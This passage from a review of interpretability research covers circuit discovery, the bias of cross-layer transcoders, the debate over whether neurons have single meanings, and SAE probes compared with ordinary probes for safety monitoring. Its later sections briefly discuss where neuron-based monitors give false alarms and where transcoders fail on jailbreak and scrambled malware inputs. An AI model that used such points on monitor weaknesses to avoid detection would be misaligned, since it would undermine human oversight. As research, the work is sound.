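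Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the parts in addition's circuit but not the other task's, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

SAE latents did not combine specificity with high reuse either. In Gemma 2 2B, latent circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, and average reuse was 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for neurons. Low reuse need not mean that the model uses a different procedure each time, though, because it could follow one procedure and still use different latents for "Mary" and "Alice". Ablating the 256 latents that recurred across indirect-object examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, while ablating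 each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template and that the latents which select the name vary with the example.

The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Circuits of equal size would therefore share about 37 per cent of their units in the first case and 72 per cent in the second. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks had low necessity, which suggests that the two methods are not equally good at this level. But the two methods' neuron circuits had about equal necessity and still overlapped by only 0.16.

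### Dependence on the data set

Circuits vary even when the task and method stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) randomly resampled the examples from the same data set and repeated the search. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, and they matched the model's predictions less closely than circuits from paraphrased prompts did.

Better estimates can reduce this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes an attribution method whose circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable when the data changed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs the search on many random subsets and keeps only the parts that provably remain in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the data set.

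More data cannot help if the examples require different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing addition with a task that listed several objects and the box each was in, then asked what one box contained. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit traced on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

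The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits joined together: 28 per cent of its edges were in both, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a data set involves a single mechanism. A researcher who did not know about the mixture could spend a long time looking for a single algorithm in the circuit.

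Ordinary data sets may contain such mixtures too. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with two people or with three. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. A circuit failed this test if its shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

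As a remedy, they grouped examples with similar attribution scores before searching for circuits. This separated different tasks perfectly, and it also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the remaining pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits found in random groups.

A model can use the same mechanism on two sets of inputs even when the circuits traced from them look different. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core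 of edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms. Testing each circuit on the other's data is therefore more informative than counting the edges they share.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

To rule out noisy methods as the source of the disagreement, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every candidate subnetwork. Their simplest example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different subnetworks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

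Each subnetwork also had 536 possible interpretations on average. Suppose, for example, that a neuron adds its two inputs, giving an activation of 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The number of possible interpretations multiplies with each neuron that allows such a choice. XOR can also be broken into different intermediate steps, as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

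The researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons such that every intervention had the predicted effect. These included matches for both algorithms, so the test did not show which one the network used. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model uses the same weights for a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations further, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to check.

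Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. After finding one subgraph for the indirect-object task, they searched for another while penalising overlap with the first. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, and each solved the task with 100 per cent accuracy when everything else was set to zero. They also found a three-edge subgraph for the task, and found good alternatives after removing any one of its edges.

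They take this as evidence that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model. Their own completeness test makes this less certain.

Deleting the first subgraph from the full model reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, although 93 per cent of the second subgraph's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In the latter case, the second subgraph shows what a part of GPT-2 can do in isolation rather than what it does in normal use.

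Neural networks sometimes contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to tell the pathways apart. If two pathways both operate, the correct account includes both, so this is a milder problem than the XOR network's, where one set of neurons supports incompatible algorithms.

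Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or change a behaviour may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. The choice between two explanations matters more when they agree on every tested input but disagree on a new one.

### Transcoders that skip steps

Attribution graphs have a further problem, because the training of a cross-layer transcoder can favour the wrong explanation. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), with inputs of +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

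*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The second layer computes ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true, so the network needs two steps.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating a single latent in the second. Its eight working latents in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on a different one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs causing the answer in one step, but in the real network, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. A transcoder trained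 separately for each layer captured the second step.

The sparsity penalty explains the preference. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little or nothing to the penalty. A TopK limit restricts only the number of active latents, so the extra layer adds nothing. Other designs penalise the length of the vector formed by joining all the latent's output directions. If a latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers, that length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total of 2. Over nine layers, the totals would be 3 and 9.

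Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of graph can also support different conclusions. Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had only memorised the phrase. The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, so the model seems to have a general mechanism that the cross-layer graph left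 out. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit and that the per-layer transcoder could have invented the intermediate step. Per-layer transcoders can also be wrong, as in a case constructed in a 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where transcoders diverge from a simple network that computes absolute values.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and that a lookup table may not be feasible for larger problems. One reader of the online version suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, to see whether its output still matched the network's. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that correct predictions are not enough for faithfulness, since two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly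 by different methods. Another reader had already tried the remedy they considered most promising, penalising the directions for each layer separately. In transcoders for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers. This was only one informal trial, but it suggests that the penalty on length is not the only cause.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require knowing the true circuit. Researchers first replace one MLP block at a time. They then replace all the blocks at once, first giving each replacement the original model's activations as input, then letting errors pass from layer to layer. A replacement that reproduces each block's computation exactly should perform about equally well in all three tests. The check can expose a bad replacement, but the lookup table in the toy network would pass because it makes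 no errors on any of the 16 inputs.

Cross-layer graphs are biased towards leaving steps out, so a missing intermediate step is weak evidence that the model skips it. A step that does appear, such as Texas in the Dallas example, is more credible.

### What interventions can confirm

Defenders of circuit tracing can point out that researchers test the important steps in the original model. The Texas swap changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's own answer to "Sacramento", and a bias in the transcoder alone would not produce that result.

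Friedman and Song (2026) ran a broader test in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and used attribution graphs to find latents that became active after the edit. Across 24 edits, activating groups of these latents in the unedited model raised the new answer's score substantially more than activating equally large groups chosen at random or by activation. For suppressing the old answer, choosing latents by their influence in the original graph worked about as well or better, which supports the graph's own ranking. But Friedman and Song tuned the strength of the intervention for each group, so the test does not show that the latents have this effect at their normal values.

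Single latents rarely had much effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* similarly reports that most latents in its cross-layer transcoders had no measurable effect when ablated alone, and attributes this to redundancy. Claims about groups of latents are therefore easier to support than claims about individual nodes in a graph.

Automated searches also recover much of what people had found by hand. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to prune GPT-2 Small's graph and applied it to behaviours it had not seen in training. The resulting circuits contained 11 of 12 known components for subject-verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms. Removing the circuits destroyed the behaviours, and random subgraphs of the same size did not reproduce them. The comparison with random subgraphs is stronger evidence than the overlap with known components, because each circuit had more than 450 edges in a graph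 with only 158 nodes and could include many of the model's heads.

Defenders can also reply that an attribution graph describes a single prompt, not a whole task, so low reuse across examples does not refute it. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced indirect-object prompts one at a time and found that the circuits fell into well-defined clusters, with different ways of identifying the right name. Across languages, the same attention heads often took part, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language.

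Circuits traced on different prompts for a task can also share a structure that counting shared units would miss. In Patel and colleagues' Dallas-style questions, the intermediate place and its latents varied, but nearly every graph contained a step representing an intermediate place. This supports a claim about the task because the researchers examined many prompts and intervened on that step. The claim covers questions with that structure, and the results on task variants give reason to test differently worded questions before extending it to them.

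## Are individual neurons the model's own units?

The units in a circuit can be latents or neurons. Latents come from a second network, and training that network can merge features, split them or skip steps of a computation. Neurons don't have these problems because they are already part of the model. Researchers turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, but since late 2025 several groups have argued that neurons in modern language models are usable units.

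### Why the neuron axes are special

One argument for neurons is that they form a privileged basis. Suppose two neurons receive inputs of 1 and −1. A ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same inputs become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotation has changed the computation. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because the surrounding weights can cancel any rotation there.

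A privileged basis makes it easier for training to line up features with neurons, but doesn't force it to. In the example from Bricken and colleagues, one neuron has to serve four contexts, and training favours giving it two unrelated meanings.

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which read the residual stream along two learned directions, called "gate" and "up". If the readings are *g* and *u*, the neuron's activation is

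*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the stream, a step called the down-projection. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If *u* is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If *g* is −3 and *u* is 2, the activation is only about −0.3, because the gate is nearly closed. Researchers often treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, called poles.

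A neuron with two input directions might seem harder to interpret than one with a single direction. But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that each pole has roughly one input direction when it is strongly active. For large positive *g*, SiLU(*g*) is close to *g*, so the activation is close to

*gu* = ((*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²)/4

The positive pole therefore responds mainly to the sum of the two directions, and the negative pole to their difference.

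### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects. They left the highest-ranked units unchanged and set each of the others to its average value.

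Earlier studies usually represented neurons by the MLP block's output, the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activations, unlike the output, have a privileged basis. Each neuron in this model adds a vector with 4,096 entries, so a circuit may need thousands of output entries to preserve what a single neuron contributes.

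Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE latents until the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the attribution method that needs only one backward pass. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all the preference for the correct verb. The SAE circuits did no better, even though they could include error terms as nodes. However, the average values preserve whatever the sentences have in common, so these neurons account only for the choice between singular and plural.

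Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, suppressing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

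The experiment shows that finding the Texas step doesn't require a learned dictionary. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a steering strength for each group, so it doesn't show that the full set of 257 is as easy to interpret. A neuron circuit may also apply only to the prompt that produced it, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across examples of a task.

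### Rereading the early evidence

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire and a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in an essay that the field had misunderstood polysemantic neurons from the start. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures of features come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron spreads from one input to related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. If superposition caused these mixtures, the grouping of features in a neuron would be close to arbitrary, and researchers would have to undo it before they could study anything.

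Much of the essay concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*. That paper described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature across those neurons so that later ones could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. This is a serious objection, because storing a feature is useful only if something retrieves it. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

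The essay's reinterpretation of the neuron that responds to cats and cars is less convincing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. But *Zoom In* had already used images optimised to excite the neuron to rule out a subtle shared property. A V shape could explain how the neuron came to respond to both, but that would not make "V shape" a good description of what excites it now.

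Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the last layer of the new network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original, which had the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, which larger networks divided into particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons instead.

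These results suggest that a network can avoid polysemantic neurons without getting larger. They are weaker evidence about why the original network had them, because the changes may have removed a real cause of superposition. So Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training. These neurons seemed to expand their responses to neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones. The result may not extend to other early image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

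A long enough chain of associations can also connect almost any two concepts. Researchers could test recursive generalization by asking people to distinguish concepts that share a neuron from randomly matched ones, without showing them how the neuron developed.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

For language models, Cammarata's preliminary estimate, based on Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and another 7 per cent have two related functions. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria all differ,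 so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges both points. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also listed some unrelated jobs for it, but on inspection these were often cases where the next word was "boat". A researcher could call this one job or several. Cammarata advises treating the figure as a rough guide.

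*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from using different criteria for whether a neuron has a single meaning. A neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. It can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the *Titanic* neuron could have a single causal role, such as making "ship" more likely, even if no short description covers all the texts that activate it.

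The essay also drew broader criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton could be right even if each neuron responds to one clear thing, because knowing what each one responds to does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

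### Testing the claim on one large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more systematic tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in this model contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token's activation to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in these experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

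This shows that few neurons matter much at any one time, but not that each has a single meaning. A neuron could be strongly active on only one token in a thousand and still respond to five unrelated things. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. They found exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado", and accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

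AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using random text makes the test easy. If a neuron for Colorado were described as "western US states", the test would rarely expose the mistake, because few random passages mention any of those states.

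A description with 95 per cent accuracy can also produce many false alarms. Suppose it is wrong on 5 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of inactive ones, and the neuron is active on 1 passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the description would flag 95 of the 100 active ones, but also 4,995 inactive ones. Only about 2 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

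Two other tests are harder to pass. In one, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with values that a language model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could undo. In the other, a language model used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. To pass this second test, a description has to capture at least one strong cause of a neuron's activity, but it could omit others.

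All these results apply best to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence, and its description is most precise, when its activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its observed range. The results also depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care especially about unusual inputs, and some, such as the scrambled malware request to Haiku, have already caused problems for transcoders.

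### Larger models use more neurons at once

The sparsity result comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. These are the results for dense models, which have no experts:

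| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every family, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose. The falling share suggests that neurons become more specialised in larger models, but a full account of a single prediction still gets longer because it has to cover more neurons.

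Explaining a specific behaviour can take far fewer neurons than explaining everything the model does on a token, so the 286,000 neurons are consistent with the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement. Their circuit only had to explain one choice between two verb forms, with average values supplying everything else. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

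The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on the counting method. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate the shared expert, which processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, keeping 12 per cent is enough to stay within the same limit on loss.

Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only legal text, its neurons can respond only to legal text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. So much of the apparent specialisation in those models came from the sorting. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

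### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most tests of polysemanticity use the texts that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines the neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, which translates internal directions into words. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

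One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the difference between what activates a neuron and how it affects the output. It is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the output toward "John". Its automated description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

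This finding removes some apparent polysemanticity, but it does not mean the neuron detects only one thing. A researcher who used the neuron to monitor for password cracking would get false alarms from text about Bible study. Any neuron that promotes one word for several reasons would have the same problem.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable from a group of neurons even if no single neuron holds it.

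### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

If neurons are natural units, other methods should find them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a transcoder latent as a match if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron pole. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, matching latents made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary but 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activations. Matches were rare in early layers.

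The latents that matched a neuron were also the most repeatable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of these matched a neuron. The layer has 20,480 poles, so the million-latent dictionary produced only about 1,500 more stable units than the model already had.

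Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so comparing the two tests whether the networks respond to small changes in the same way. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that matched neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while the others reached only about 0.05.

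In tests of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contribution of latents that matched known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing the contribution of the other latents that affected the same part of the output had no strong effect.

This is better evidence for neurons than two runs of the same method would be, because the transcoders had no access to individual neurons during training. But a transcoder latent has almost the same form as a neuron. It reads one direction, applies a threshold and adds a fixed vector. A method limited to units of this form may copy neurons easily even if the model's natural units are groups of neurons.

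Transcoder latents also matched some concepts that individual neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76 per cent of them, the best transcoder latent was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although it reached 20 per cent in a mixture-of-experts model. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings. Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons responded only to red. The researchers aren't sure that the model itself represents such latents as units.

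The comparison also depends on whether the goal is to reproduce activations or predictions. A few dozen of the strongest neurons per layer reproduced the MLP block's output much less accurately than a transcoder did. But after the researchers added a trained linear correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoder did. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

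### Building or finding other units

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, neurons would cover only part of a transformer, because attention heads have none. Neuron circuits usually freeze the attention patterns, so, like the original attribution graphs, they don't explain how those patterns form. Two other approaches look for units throughout the network, one by changing how the model learns and the other by splitting up its weights.

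Weight-sparse training forces most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Arora and colleagues cite it as a way to train models that have sparse circuits from the start. It also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the axes would usually remove the sparsity. For example, a neuron that reads only 40 of the stream's 4,000 entries would usually have non-zero weights on nearly all of them after a rotation. But developers have to train a new model this way, and its circuits need not match those of an existing model.

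*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a related method that restricts activations instead of weights. The model keeps only its most active neurons on each token, like a TopK SAE. The automated interpretability score for 100 randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.866, 43 per cent higher than for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The ordinary model must therefore have scored about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are clean in every model, though Cammarata's estimate concerns much larger models.

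Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and divides its weights into parts. The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called VPD, writes each weight matrix *W* approximately as a sum:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + *U*₃*V*₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads the input along one direction *V* and writes along another direction *U*. An extra term for each matrix makes the sum exact. The subcomponents are trained to be simple, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A subcomponent can be one neuron's weights or a pattern that spans several neurons or attention heads.

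The model's output must also stay about the same when researchers ablate any combination of the subcomponents it supposedly doesn't need. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same result. Ablating both changes nothing, so if researchers only ablated them together, they would conclude that both are unnecessary. Ablating only the first changes the result by 5. VPD searches for the partial ablations that do the most damage, so it doesn't discard pairs like this. In an online summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this search seemed important for identifying which parts of a circuit mattered.

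The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy, split features less often, and produced units that were about as interpretable. It also worked on attention, where most subcomponents spanned several heads. One pair of subcomponents together detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". As a further test, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicted emotions.

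Goodfire, where VPD's lead researchers work, introduced the method by saying that neurons and attention heads often do not match clear functional roles. Cammarata and Tigges, who also work there, later published a more favourable view of neurons. The two approaches have not yet been compared on equal terms, because the model that Tigges and colleagues studied has about 500 times as many parameters as the one used for VPD.

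### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), who worked on VPD, takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects a typical model to have something like superposition in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons.

One reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP blocks do. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 dimensions and carries the output of about 459,000 neurons, while each MLP block has 14,336 neurons for its own computation. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Their combined effect on the reading of an unrelated later neuron would typically be about 1.6, which is larger than the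 effect of 1 from a single neuron it should read. Training can find better directions than random ones, but a second source of errors would make the problem harder.

The last reason comes from VPD, which can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so it could have found superposition among the neurons. It found fewer active MLP subcomponents than neurons. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show that the subcomponents coincide with individual neurons.

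Turner and colleagues disagree with Linsefors and consider the neurons polysemantic, but their work on the residual stream matters even if Linsefors is right. Researchers can calculate the connection between two neurons in different layers by taking the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input direction. In a crowded stream, these products are rarely exactly zero, so two neurons that are never active on the same text can still have a strong calculated connection. Turner and colleagues call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour "interference weights". Clean neurons would make the nodes of a circuit easier to label, but researchers would still need to run the model to learn which connections it uses.

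## Have these methods helped with safety work?

Researchers can use a latent or a neuron without settling whether it is one of the model's own units. In safety work, they have tried using latents and neurons for detection and discovery. In detection, they know what to look for, such as users asking for help with a crime, and want a monitor that flags it. In discovery, they look for faults that nobody has thought of. SAEs face stronger competition in detection, because researchers can collect labelled examples and train an ordinary probe instead.

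### Detecting a known property

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 data sets. Each data set contained texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. The ordinary probes used the whole activation at the text's last token, mostly from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The researchers expected this restriction to help when training data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful properties is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

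They tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's existing methods would help. For each data set, they trained five ordinary types of probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks, chose the one that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 data sets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a candidate can lower the test score because the new candidate sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

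SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement on average when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 per cent, or flipped up to half of the labels. On eight further data sets, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language or described cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression on the whole activation often performed better than SAE probes on these data sets.

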